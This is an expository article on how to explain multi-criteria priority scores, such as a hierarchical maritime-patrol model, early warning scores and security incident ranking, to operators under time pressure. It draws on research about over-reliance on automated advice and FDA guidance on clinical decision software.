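# Explaining computed priority scores to operators under time pressure

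## Priority scores and the operators who act on them

A priority score is a number that a system computes for each item, such as a ship, aircraft, patient or security alert, so that people can rank the items and deal with the most pressing ones first. The operators who act on the ranking usually know their work well, whether it is naval interception or nursing, but know almost nothing about the mathematics of the score. They often have only seconds or minutes for each item. Explaining a score means telling the operator which features of a particular ship or patient produced it, in a form that a busy person can act on.

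The main example below is a maritime patrol described in *Explaining Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding Models with an Extended Shapley Value* (Labreuche and Fossier, 2018). The patrol watches an area of sea for illegal activity and scores every ship there in real time. The score rises when a ship looks suspicious or when the patrol would have to move quickly to catch it.

Air defence crews face a similar ranking problem with less time. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) proposes a system that gives each aircraft a threat value between 0 and 1 for each site the crew protects, such as a bridge or a fuel depot. The value might depend on how soon the aircraft could reach the site or how directly it is heading there. The system weights each value by the importance of the site, then adds up the weighted values for each aircraft to rank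 them. A fire control officer decides which aircraft to engage and can override the ranking.

In emergency triage, hospital and ambulance staff in England use a score that the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out in full. Staff give points to six vital signs (breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature) according to how far each is from normal. They then add up the points, plus 2 if the patient needs supplemental oxygen. A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent review, and 7 or more for an emergency assessment.

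Security teams at large companies face up to 232 incidents a day and never resolve about half of them, according to earlier research cited in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026). The paper describes the score that ranks incidents in Microsoft Defender, a security product. Microsoft's documentation lists severity, the importance of the affected machines and the rarity of the alerts among the score's inputs. Analysts see the score together with the factors that added most to it.

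### Flat models, hierarchical models and interaction

Each input to a score, such as a patient's pulse or a ship's speed, is called a criterion. Criteria come in different units, so a model first converts each one to points on a common scale. It then combines the points using a rule called an aggregation function.

A flat model combines all the criteria in one step. The Defender score is flat because it is a sum of separate terms. The early warning score is also flat, but the response to it can depend on how the points are distributed as well as on the total. For example, a patient with 1 point on each of three vital signs has the same total as a patient with 3 points on one sign and none elsewhere. Under the Royal College's rules, a nurse assesses the patient with three mild abnormalities, but the patient with one extreme reading needs an urgent review by a clinician, usually a ward doctor.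 Even with a score this simple, someone who sees only the total can miss the need for an urgent review.

A hierarchical model combines a few criteria at a time into named sub-scores, or intermediate nodes, and then combines those nodes, perhaps through further nodes, into the final score. It can be drawn as a tree with the criteria at the tips. Labreuche and Fossier consider this structure practical because models often have more than 20 criteria, and an expert can sensibly judge the trade-offs among two or three at a time but not among 20 at once.

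The nodes also give people terms for discussing a score. *Explanation with the Winter value* (Labreuche, 2022) describes a passenger satisfaction score for a metro line that combines four measures of service on three stretches of line at two types of hour, for a total of 24 criteria. An operator would struggle to discuss all 24, but could naturally ask about "peak hours on the first stretch", which is a node in the tree.

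Sometimes the tree makes no difference to the scores. This happens when every stage is a weighted sum, meaning that the model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. For example, if a node has weight 0.5 in the final score and is the plain average of two criteria, each criterion has weight 0.25 in the final score. The modeller could apply those weights directly and delete the node without changing any score, so the node serves only as a heading.

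Weighted sums can't represent interaction, though, and interaction is where scores become hard to explain. Two criteria interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Grabisch and Labreuche (2010), in *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals*, show the problem with three options and two criteria:

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
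| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

The decision maker likes balance, so she prefers A to both B and C, and she has no preference between B and C. A weighted sum scores B and C equally only if the two criteria have the same weight, w. But then A scores 0.8w and B scores w, so B ranks above A for any positive w.

Grabisch and Labreuche solve this by weighting the pair of criteria as well as each one alone. With a weight of 1 for the pair and 0.3 for each criterion alone, A scores 0.4 and the other two score 0.3, as the decision maker wanted. Their general version of this method is the Choquet integral. The maritime model uses a simple form in which only pairs interact.

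### The maritime patrol model

Labreuche and Fossier's model has six criteria. In their example, each criterion is either low (0) or high (1), though the method also accepts values in between. A high value always means more priority.

1. Mismatch between the identity data that the ship broadcasts (through the Automatic Identification System, AIS) and what radar detects.
2. Suspicion of drug smuggling.
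3. Suspicion of human smuggling.
4. Current speed, since smugglers often use fast boats to avoid interception.
5. Maximum speed since the patrol first detected the ship, which stands for the urgency of an interception.
6. Proximity to shore, since smuggling ships often try to reach land as fast as they can.

The operational commander, who is the operator here, groups them like this:

```
10  Priority score
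├── 1  Identity mismatch
├── 7  Suspicion of illegal activity
│      ├── 2  Drug smuggling
│      └── 3  Human smuggling
└── 9  Capability to escape interception
       ├── 6  Proximity to shore
       └── 8  Kinematics
              ├── 4  Current speed
              └── 5  Maximum speed
```

Write u1 to u6 for the values of the six criteria, and v7, v8 and v9 for the values of the intermediate nodes. The mismatch criterion feeds straight into the top of the tree, so v1 is the same as u1. The formulas are:

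```
v7    = 0.2 u3 + 0.8 max(u2, u3)
v8    = (u4 + u5) / 2
v9    = 0.2 u6 + 0.2 v8 + 0.6 max(u6, v8)
score = ( max(v1, v7) + min(v1, v9) + min(v7, v9) ) / 3
```

The max of two values is the larger one. It works like "or" because one high value is enough to make the result high, and a second adds nothing. The min is the smaller one, and it works like "and" because both values have to be high for the result to be high. Labreuche and Fossier call criteria joined by max redundant and criteria joined by min complementary.

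The score for suspicion of illegal activity (v7) is 0.8 for a ship suspected only of drug smuggling and 1 for a ship suspected only of human smuggling, which the commander considers slightly more important. A ship suspected of both also scores 1, so drug suspicion adds nothing to the score if the patrol already suspects the ship of human smuggling.

**Kinematics (v8)** is a plain average of the ship's maximum and current speed criteria, with no interaction between them. A ship's maximum speed can't be lower than its current speed, so if both criteria use the same cut-off for "high", a value of 0.5 can only mean that the ship was fast earlier and has since slowed down.

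**Capability to escape interception (v9)** is 0.8 if a ship is either fast or close to land, and 1 if it is both.

The priority score is the average of three terms. The first, max(v1, v7), is high if the ship has an identity mismatch or is suspected of smuggling. The second, min(v1, v9), is high if the ship has an identity mismatch and could escape. The third, min(v7, v9), is high if the ship is suspected of smuggling and could escape.

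Another example is a ship that has an identity mismatch but is not suspected of smuggling. It is fast, has been fast since the patrol first detected it, and is near the shore. For this ship, u1, u4, u5 and u6 are 1, and u2 and u3 are 0.

- Suspicion of illegal activity: v7 = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0 = 0
- Kinematics: v8 = (1 + 1) / 2 = 1
- Capability to escape: v9 = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1
- Priority score: (max(1, 0) + min(1, 1) + min(0, 1)) / 3 = (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3

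What would the score be if the facts were different? Working through the formula for the extreme values of the three top-level inputs gives this:

| Grounds for suspicion | Easy to intercept (v9 = 0) | Hard to intercept (v9 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Identity mismatch only | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Smuggling suspicion only (v7 = 1) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Both | 1/3 | 1 |

Being hard to intercept adds nothing to the score of an unsuspicious ship, a third to the score of a ship with one ground for suspicion, and two thirds if both grounds are present. A speedboat racing towards a beach scores exactly 0 if nobody has a reason to suspect it, although Labreuche and Fossier write only that the risk is "not so high" for such a ship. If a ship is easy to intercept, a second ground for suspicion doesn't change its score.

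So the question "how much does speed matter in this model?" has no single answer, which is the main reason explaining the score takes some work. A modeller can't avoid this by flattening the tree because, as Labreuche and Fossier point out, no single Choquet integral over the six criteria reproduces this model.

### Why the commander gets a short answer

The formulas above explain the score of 2/3 completely, and anyone with a few quiet minutes can check them. Labreuche and Fossier argue against giving the commander this kind of explanation, because the commander is stressed, short of time and not a specialist in such models. They aim for an explanation that is "simple and incomplete". Their example is a statement that the priority has risen mainly because of the change in the identity mismatch, not because of the ship's increasing speed. The statement is one sentence long and directs the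 commander to a fact about the ship. This kind of statement is based on a calculation of how much each criterion contributed, and it can answer several different questions, such as why this ship and not that one, or why now.

I find it hard to imagine a commander on watch who would rather have the four formulas.

The short answer is true, but it leaves out that speed and position count only in combination with the mismatch. Suppose the commander hears that the ship scores 2/3 mainly because of the mismatch, which then turns out to come from a faulty transmitter. The score drops to 0, but the commander could reasonably expect some priority to remain, since the ship is still fast and close to land.

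Labreuche and Fossier base their case for incomplete explanations on a description of the commander's job and leave tests with real users to future work, so it is only a reasonable starting assumption. The case also depends on the model. A nurse's early warning chart already shows the complete explanation, which is a handful of small numbers and their total, with the extreme readings in colour. Shortening it would save her almost no time. The maritime score has three intermediate values and several interactions, so shortening its explanation saves a lot of time.

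The commander knows the system's terms better than an outsider would, because the tree follows the commander's own grouping of the criteria and the formulas follow the commander's stated preferences. The commander therefore needs no explanation of a phrase like "capability to escape interception", even if the formula behind it needs one. An officer who inherits the system from somebody else may need the phrase explained too.

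### What "usable" means

An explanation is usable if it helps an operator make a better decision than the same operator would make from the score alone by the same deadline. Time spent reading counts against the explanation, so even an accurate one is useless if it takes a minute to absorb and the decision is due in thirty seconds. Where delay does harm, reaching the right decision sooner counts in the explanation's favour.

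This standard differs from both completeness and popularity. Labreuche and Fossier want explanations partly to build trust and acceptance, understandably, since an operator who distrusts a score will ignore it. But trust only helps when the score is right. An explanation that persuades a commander to chase the wrong ship makes the decision worse, even if the commander finds it clear.

The Defender score meets some of these standards better than others. The factors it displays are exact, because they are the largest terms in the sum that produces the score. Freitas and colleagues surveyed 17 customers after launch, and all 17 said the factors helped them understand the reasoning behind the score. But only 10 gave a plain yes when asked whether the scores reflected the priority of incidents; 6 said partially and 1 said no, so at least some customers understood the score and still had doubts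 about it.

That is good evidence that these customers liked the explanations, although Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and self-selected. It is not evidence that the explanations improved decisions. In their usage data, analysts opened alert details 5.8% more often for the incidents that the score ranks highest than for those that a ranking by severity would put on top, but this compares two rankings, and they decline to interpret it as a gain in productivity. They report no comparison between analysts who saw the factors and analysts who saw only the score, which would be needed to tell whether the factors are usable in the sense defined here.

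## How much explanation the available time allows

An explanation has to fit into the time left by the operator's other work. A designer can estimate that time with a time budget, which lists everything the operator has to read, check and do before the deadline for acting, and how long each step takes. Ideally, the designer measures these times by watching real operators on a busy day.

Suppose the patrol commander has 60 seconds to decide whether to send a boat after a ship. With invented times, the budget might look like this:

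| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Find the ship on the chart and read its score | 6 |
| Check the score against the radar picture and recent radio traffic | 20 |
| Choose a boat and give the order | 18 |
| Allowance for one interruption | 8 |
| Left for an explanation | 8 |

Most people read about four words a second, so eight seconds is enough for a sentence or two. With a 45-second deadline, though, the commander is seven seconds short even without an explanation to read. The commander will probably skip the check, because the boat can't leave without an order.

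The deadline may come from an event, such as the ship reaching the beach, but it often comes from workload. Pathologists usually face a pile of specimens rather than a countdown on each one, as Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) note in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. A security analyst who had to clear 232 incidents alone in an eight-hour shift would have about two minutes for each.

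### What an explanation costs and what it saves

The budget above assumes that an explanation only adds time to a decision, and some measurements support that. In the experiment in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI suggestion and then chose again. The second choice took 1.9 times as long with the important features highlighted as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart of their importance, and 4.0 times as long with a text describing it. If the commander needs four seconds to weigh a bare score, those ratios would add about 4, 9 and 12 seconds, and only the highlighting would fit into the budget.

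These times show how long people took, which is not necessarily how long they needed. Someone with a deadline would read faster and probably take in less. Participants spent only about half as long on the second choice when the AI agreed with their first one. A time budget should therefore assume that the operator and the score disagree, because that case is slower and is also the one in which an explanation is most likely to matter.

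Extra time doesn't guarantee a better decision. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the most persuasive explanations made people much slower, but accuracy hardly differed between types of explanation.

Studies of people who manage uninhabited vehicles suggest the opposite. These studies vary transparency, or how much of an aid's reasoning the display shows. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people made correct decisions faster and more often with a fuller display. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, also found that decisions were faster with a high level of information than with a medium one. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, most studies find that fuller displays either speed up decisions or don't affect their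 speed.

A likely reason for the difference is that some explanations save the operator part of the checking. For example, a line that shows the ship's broadcast identity next to the radar reading might take three seconds to read and save ten seconds of looking up both. A general paragraph about why identity mismatches matter would save no time. The designer therefore has to measure both the time an explanation takes to read and the time it saves, and the budget should count both.

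### What hurried people do

The psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson found that people who have to choose in limited time first work faster. If that isn't enough, they look at fewer of the available facts. Under severe pressure, they stop weighing facts against each other and switch to a simple rule, such as picking the option that is best on the most important criterion. This can be sensible, because a simple rule that someone has time to finish applying may work better than a careful comparison they have to abandon halfway.

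A hurried commander who falls back on a simple rule like "chase the fastest boat" can go wrong when the score depends on interactions between factors. The commander will go after a speedboat that nobody suspects, which the patrol model scores at 0. An explanation that sets out several trade-offs won't help much, because the commander has stopped making trade-offs.

In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) had participants look for target letters in simulated medical images and recorded how they searched with a mouse-over method. Participants searched less when they were hurried, and also when they had a highly reliable aid.

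Later research suggests that time pressure could push operators either towards the score or towards their own hunch. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, expect an AI recommendation to act as an anchor, a first value that people start from and adjust away from, and expect hurried people to stop adjusting too soon. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, cite a study in which criminal investigators under time pressure relied more on their existing beliefs than on outside information, although a study of software testers found no significant effect of this kind. Which tendency is stronger may depend on whether the operator sees the score before forming a hunch.

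A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes models that calculate time pressure from the time available and the time required, so a 12-second deadline can be ample for one task and too short for another. But people can also feel rushed when they have enough time. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, offered participants a bonus for judging correctly within 30 seconds whether a hotel review was fake. Participants took 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 when there was no limit, and judged slightly worse. So operators need enough time for the task, but they may still rush when they have it.

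### Does haste make people follow wrong advice?

Swaroop and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on this question. Participants acted as doctors to sick aliens and used each alien's symptoms and a set of rules to choose a medicine. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Its explanation named one intermediate conclusion, such as "low blood pressure", that led to the recommended medicine. This resembles explaining a ship's score by naming a node like "capability to escape".

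Some participants saw the recommendation and explanation along with the question. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answers. A third group received a random mix of advice first, advice afterwards and no advice, and a fourth never received advice. To create time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues put timers on the screen, including one for a recommended but unenforced limit of 60 seconds per alien.

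In the first experiment, all 159 participants completed both timed and untimed blocks. Those who saw the advice first followed bad recommendations (wrong or second-best) 51% of the time without a timer and 56% with one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The difference was probably small because participants who had worked against the clock kept hurrying after it was removed. A crew coming out of a busy spell may likewise keep rushing through a quiet one.

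The second experiment, with 316 people, avoided this problem by giving each person either a timer throughout or none at all. In these results, over-reliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed:

| Advice | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds, no timer | Seconds, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | n/a | n/a |
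| Before own answer | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| After own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Random mix | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

This time, time pressure clearly increased over-reliance on advice that came first, from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008). But that group's accuracy barely fell, probably because people who follow advice more readily also follow it more often when it is right. Everyone in both experiments saw an explanation with each recommendation, so the results can't show whether naming the intermediate conclusion helped, hurt or made no difference.

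Professionals may behave differently from laypeople treating aliens, so the study by Rosbach and colleagues is valuable despite its small size. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The AI's bad advice led experts to abandon a correct judgement about a clinical threshold in 38 of 560 cases (about 7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without it.

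But those mistakes got bigger under time pressure, with the average error in the 19 cases rising from 19 to 28 percentage points. Across all the images, experts also moved further towards the AI's estimate when hurried, from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The change in overall reliance is statistically significant, but there were too few cases to properly test the increase in the size of the mistakes.

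Two further papers report similar results from 28 pathology experts. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach and colleagues report that time pressure increased reliance on the AI but weakened the experts' tendency to favour advice that matched their own mistaken estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The three papers probably draw on one experiment, so they shouldn't count as three confirmations.

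Other results are messier:

- van Rossum (2025), in *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis with 74 participants, found that people with enough time tended to disagree with an AI that was right only 60% of the time. Time pressure reduced this healthy suspicion but didn't make them rely more on an AI that was right 80% of the time.
- Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, gave 36 military cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide on simulated drone attacks. They expected haste to increase reliance on the AI and change the decisions, but they report no such effect on the share of attacks. Participants did feel slightly less responsible when hurried (71 against 73 on a scale from −100 to 100).
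- An earlier luggage-screening study by Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds per X-ray. Salatino and colleagues cite it as a case of people accepting many wrong recommendations, while Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that time pressure can reduce reliance.

People under time pressure do seem to rely more on an aid, but this doesn't always lead to more wrong decisions. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools "robust", and tests a new measure of reliance against it. That is too strong for operators who act on scores.

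It also isn't clear that a slower human check would fix the problem. In Rieger and Manzey's visual-search experiments, time pressure made people worse at spotting targets when they worked without the aid, but not when they had it. The person and the aid together did worse than the aid alone at both speeds, so time pressure can't explain the shortfall. If the aid is very reliable and the operator has no information that the aid lacks, checking can make the result worse. A patrol commander usually does have extra information, such as which local ferry has a broken transmitter, and the time budget should reserve time to use it.

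### Does a fuller display make up for lost time?

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject each piece of automated advice on assigning uninhabited vehicles to missions. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload. A fuller display of the reasoning behind the advice made them more accurate, but it didn't cancel the harm done by the shorter deadline.

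The fuller display helped, but it did not make up for the missing 13 seconds. If a manager halves the decision time, a better explanation is unlikely to compensate for the lost time.

Haduong and Smith got a more discouraging result. Their 302 participants first judged hotel reviews on their own, then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. One group got no explanation, one saw the words that pointed towards each verdict highlighted, and one read a short written reason. Without a time limit, written reasons made people more likely to correct a wrong answer after good advice and to keep a right answer despite bad advice. A 30-second limit eliminated this gain. One participant reported checking the untimed reviews for typos and missing punctuation, but just following the AI when timed.

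Explanations remained useful under time pressure in the vehicle study but not in the hotel study, which may be partly because of their quality. In the hotel study, ChatGPT wrote a justification for whichever verdict it received and could have done the same for the opposite verdict, so the reader had little to check. The task was also close to guesswork, since people can normally spot fake reviews only 55% of the time. An explanation of a patrol score can point to facts the commander can verify, so the vehicle study is the closer match. But neither experiment involved working operators, and the comparison between them is only suggestive.

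### Showing the score before or after the operator's own judgement

The second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues suggests that hurried people are more careful if they answer before they see the advice. Under the timer, answering first cut over-reliance from 59% to 44%, but it took 14 seconds longer per question and accuracy was about the same (0.76 against 0.74). The extra time is worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation does much more harm than following a right one does good.

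The delay may be more worthwhile for some people and cases than for others. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who tended to over-rely on the AI and those who didn't. On hard questions under time pressure, answering before seeing the advice raised the over-reliers' accuracy from 55% to 70%. The others were just as accurate, and faster, when they saw the advice first. A system could therefore ask for the operator's own view only in difficult cases, such as when the model's confidence is low. This was an exploratory analysis of people who received a random mix of advice, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

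The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe earlier work by Cao and colleagues, in which less time for the first answer didn't consistently change reliance on the advice, but less time to reconsider usually reduced it. An operator who commits to a judgement and then has only a few seconds to look at the score will probably ignore it.

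Ranking ships by priority score already advises the commander, who can't judge a ship without being influenced by its score if the score put it at the top of the list. A partial solution is to show the ship's raw facts first, then show the score and its explanation after the commander has marked the ship as suspicious or not. With dozens of ships on screen, this is only practical for the few decisions that are hard to undo.

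### Can an explanation be a safeguard when time is short?

Some decisions leave so little time that an explanation arguably can't protect anyone from a wrong score. To correct an error, the operator has to read the explanation, compare it with information the model didn't have, and change the decision, so the explanation doesn't help if there is only time to read it.

US law exempts some programs that advise doctors and nurses from regulation as medical devices if they meet four conditions. One is that the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's interpretation of that law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails this condition, however clear its explanation, because the professional is unlikely to have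 enough time for the review.

The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules on a program that predicts future heart disease from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The same program stays under FDA oversight if it predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis or stroke, probably the closest of the FDA's examples to a priority score, also stays under oversight. Manufacturers can still sell such software, but they can't avoid device regulation by showing an explanation on the screen.

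The current edition, dated 29 January 2026, replaces one issued earlier that month and relaxes several of the FDA's positions. According to the National Law Review, the FDA no longer considers time-critical use under the condition about supporting a professional's decisions. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), confirm in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that urgency still counts under the separate condition about independent review.

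The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, see no practical change for urgent software, since the FDA already regulated it. They criticise the line between urgent and non-urgent software as vague. A 24-hour prediction is too urgent and a long-term one is acceptable, but developers can't tell how the FDA will treat predictions in between.

The FDA's stated reason is that people over-rely on automation more when they must act urgently, and it cites one 2004 conference paper for this. The newer experiments give that claim some support, though the pathologists accepted harmful advice equally often at both speeds.

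There are good objections to the FDA's position. In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, a fuller display still improved decisions at 12 seconds, so if there is a time limit below which explanations stop working, it must be under 12 seconds for that task. Some checks also take only a glance. A commander who knows about the ferry's broken transmitter can tell that the score is wrong from the words "identity mismatch" alone.

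Hurried people also do badly without any aid. Under the timer, Swaroop's participants scored 0.51 with no advice and 0.74 with advice up front. Rosbach's hurried pathologists missed the true percentage by about 15 points without aid and by about 12 with it. These results are a good argument for keeping the score, but they don't show that the explanation protects anyone when the score is wrong.

The FDA's view is a sensible default. A designer should count an explanation as a safeguard only if operators working to the real deadline catch more wrong scores with it than without it. No single time threshold suits every system, since a display helped people assign vehicles in 12 seconds, while a 30-second limit cancelled the benefit of written reasons about hotel reviews.

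### When there is too little time

If the explanation doesn't fit in the available time, operators can learn it earlier, in training. The commander could learn ashore that a ship's speed and position add nothing to its score unless there are grounds for suspicion. At sea, a label of two or three words would then be enough to remind the commander of the rest. Training alone won't satisfy the FDA, though, because the agency assumes in its examples of acceptable software that the professional has both the training and the time to understand the basis for a recommendation.

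The explanation can also come afterwards. If the system records the inputs behind each score, the crew can review a wasted chase at the end of the watch, find the faulty transmitter and correct the data. This is too late for the boat that has already gone, but it may prevent the next mistake. Neither approach has much direct evidence, because the experiments above that used explanations showed them on the screen while people were deciding.

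Some time pressure is avoidable. Haduong and Smith's participants finished with ten seconds to spare, perhaps partly because they could see a countdown. A display shouldn't show a countdown unless the deadline is real. Haduong and Smith also suggest slowing people down when there is time left, as Swaroop and colleagues propose for hard cases.

The most dependable option is to limit the actions a high score can trigger, because that works even if nobody reads the explanation. In a hospital, a high score could prompt a nurse to repeat the measurements at once, while a change of treatment waits for a clinician's own assessment. On patrol, a high score could be enough to hail a ship or send a boat towards it, but not to board it. The boat can turn back, and while it is under way the commander can make the check there wasn't time for in the first 45 seconds.

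## Choosing the question and the comparison

A one- or two-sentence explanation can answer only one question, so the designer has to work out which one the operator is asking. Labreuche and Fossier list what the patrol commander wants to know: which criteria matter most on average, why one ship's priority is higher, why a ship's priority has risen in the last few minutes, and what would raise a low score the most. "Why is it higher?" can mean higher than usual or higher than another particular ship, so there are five questions in all.

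Each question implies a comparison. The item, earlier state or typical case on the other side of the comparison is the reference.

| Question | Reference | When the commander might ask |
|---|---|---|
| What matters in general? | The lowest and highest possible cases | In training |
| Why is this ship's score high? | A typical ship | When first noticing the ship |
| Why is it above that one? | The other ship | When only one boat is free |
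| Why has it just risen? | The same ship at the commander's last look | After an alert |
| What should we check next? | The worst case still possible | When some facts are missing |

### Why "why" needs a comparison

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews how philosophers and psychologists think people explain things to each other. He concludes that people explain an event (the fact) by contrasting it with something else they expected (the foil). In his example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot explains both.

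The same thing can go wrong on patrol. If a commander wonders why the top ship on the list ranks above another when both have an identity mismatch, the explanation "It has an identity mismatch" doesn't help.

People often leave the foil unstated. If a designer reads "why is it high?" as "why is it high rather than not high?", the answer has to list every cause, according to an argument by the philosopher Peter Lipton that Miller reports. A definite foil, such as a typical ship, allows a much shorter answer. The system can often infer the foil from what the operator has just done. A commander who opens an alert probably wants to know what changed, and one who selects two ships probably wants to compare them.

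Miller also finds that people expect an explanation to give one or two causes, not all of them. They prefer causes that differ between the fact and the foil, and they prefer unusual causes to ordinary ones. Faulty seals explain why the Challenger space shuttle exploded, but oxygen in the air doesn't, even though the explosion needed both. By the same reasoning, "it is fast" explains little about a vessel's priority score in waters full of fast ferries.

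Most of this research is about everyday explanations rather than explanations for experts with a deadline. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), which compares ways to explain a refused loan, notes that fuller explanations tend to reduce bias. Miller's account is a good reason to try short comparisons first, but they still need testing.

### How the reference changes the answer

The simplest way to measure a factor's effect is to start from the reference, change that factor alone and recalculate the score. Here are the results for two ships that are both slow and far from shore at the start:

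| | No suspicion at first | Smuggling suspicion at first (v7 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0 | 1/3 |
| Identity mismatch alone | +1/3 | 0 |
| Full capability to escape alone | 0 | +1/3 |
| Both | +2/3 | +2/3 |

Both ships change in the same way and their scores rise by the same amount, but the explanations should differ. The mismatch matters most for the unsuspected ship, while speed and position matter most for the suspected smuggler.

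In both columns, the separate effects add up to 1/3, but the score rises by 2/3. The remaining 1/3 appears only when both changes are present, so it can't be attributed to either change alone.

Working backwards doesn't solve the problem. If the first ship has both changes and a score of 2/3, removing the mismatch lowers the score by 2/3 and removing the capability to escape lowers it by 1/3. These effects add up to 1, which is more than the whole score. Contribution methods, such as the Shapley value, divide the overlap so that the parts add up to the actual difference.

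### What matters in general

A general answer has to cover both ends of the scale. Starting from the lowest possible case, adding a mismatch raises the score by 1/3, while adding capability to escape doesn't change it. Starting from the highest, removing the mismatch lowers the score by 1/3, and removing the capability to escape lowers it by 2/3. Labreuche and Fossier's method averages over such cases and rates the two factors as equally important. That rating is a fair summary of the model but a poor explanation of either ship's score in the table.

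Even a correct average over the whole scale can mislead if real items fall in only part of that scale. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with eight college applicants, whose score weights school grades at 0.4, a test at 0.4 and an essay at 0.2. Ranking by the essay alone puts the same four applicants on top as the full score does (the fourth only by a tie-break), because essay marks vary more at the top than the other marks do. Similarly, if nearly every ship in an area is slow, speed will rarely decide which ship comes first, however much it could change the score.

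### Which ship is typical?

To explain why one item scored high, it is often best to compare it with a typical case. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) argues that in medicine, a measurement such as blood pressure doesn't indicate risk by itself, but a departure from its typical value might.

The choice of typical case matters even when the reference score stays the same. The ship from earlier has an identity mismatch, is fast and near the shore, and scores 2/3. In open water, a typical ship might be slow, far from shore and unsuspected, with a score of 0. Compared with that ship, the mismatch alone adds 1/3, and the rest of the difference also depends on speed and position. In a ferry lane, a typical ship might be fast, near the shore and unsuspected, also with a score of 0. The mismatch is then the only difference, so it accounts for the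 full 2/3.

Both explanations are correct, but the ferry comparison is probably more useful to a commander who watches ferries all day. The designer should therefore take the typical case from the items the operator usually sees. A patrol that moves from a ferry lane to a fishing ground needs a new typical case.

Comparing a score with the average can mislead when a few very high scores pull up the mean. Pliatsika and colleagues examine a ranking with this problem, which orders 189 US computer science departments by their research publications. More than 70% of the departments score below the mean, so most or all of a department's features can appear to count against it. Using the median instead would avoid some of this distortion.

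### Why is this ship above that one?

Suppose two ships both have an identity mismatch and no smuggling suspicion. One is fast and near the shore and scores 2/3, while the other is slow and far out and scores 1/3. Because both ships have the mismatch, it explains none of the gap, which comes entirely from speed and position.

A designer who already has an explanation for each ship might subtract one from the other. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022) uses this method for models that derive a preference from each item's own score. The differences add up to the gap between the two scores, but the difference for a single factor can be odd. If each explanation starts from the lowest case and splits any overlap equally, the mismatch contributes 1/2 to the fast ship's score and 1/3 to the slow ship's. Subtracting leaves 1/6 for the mismatch, even though it is identical on both ships.

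Using the other ship as the reference avoids this, and Pliatsika and colleagues do the same in their pairwise method. In their example, Georgia Tech's department ranks fifth and Stanford's sixth, although Stanford is ahead in three of the four research areas. Georgia Tech leads only in systems research (7.8 against 5.4), so that area explains why it ranks higher. The contributions of the four areas add up to half the difference in rank, because the method measures from the midpoint between the two departments. A designer who wants to show the full difference would have to double them.

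### Why has it just risen?

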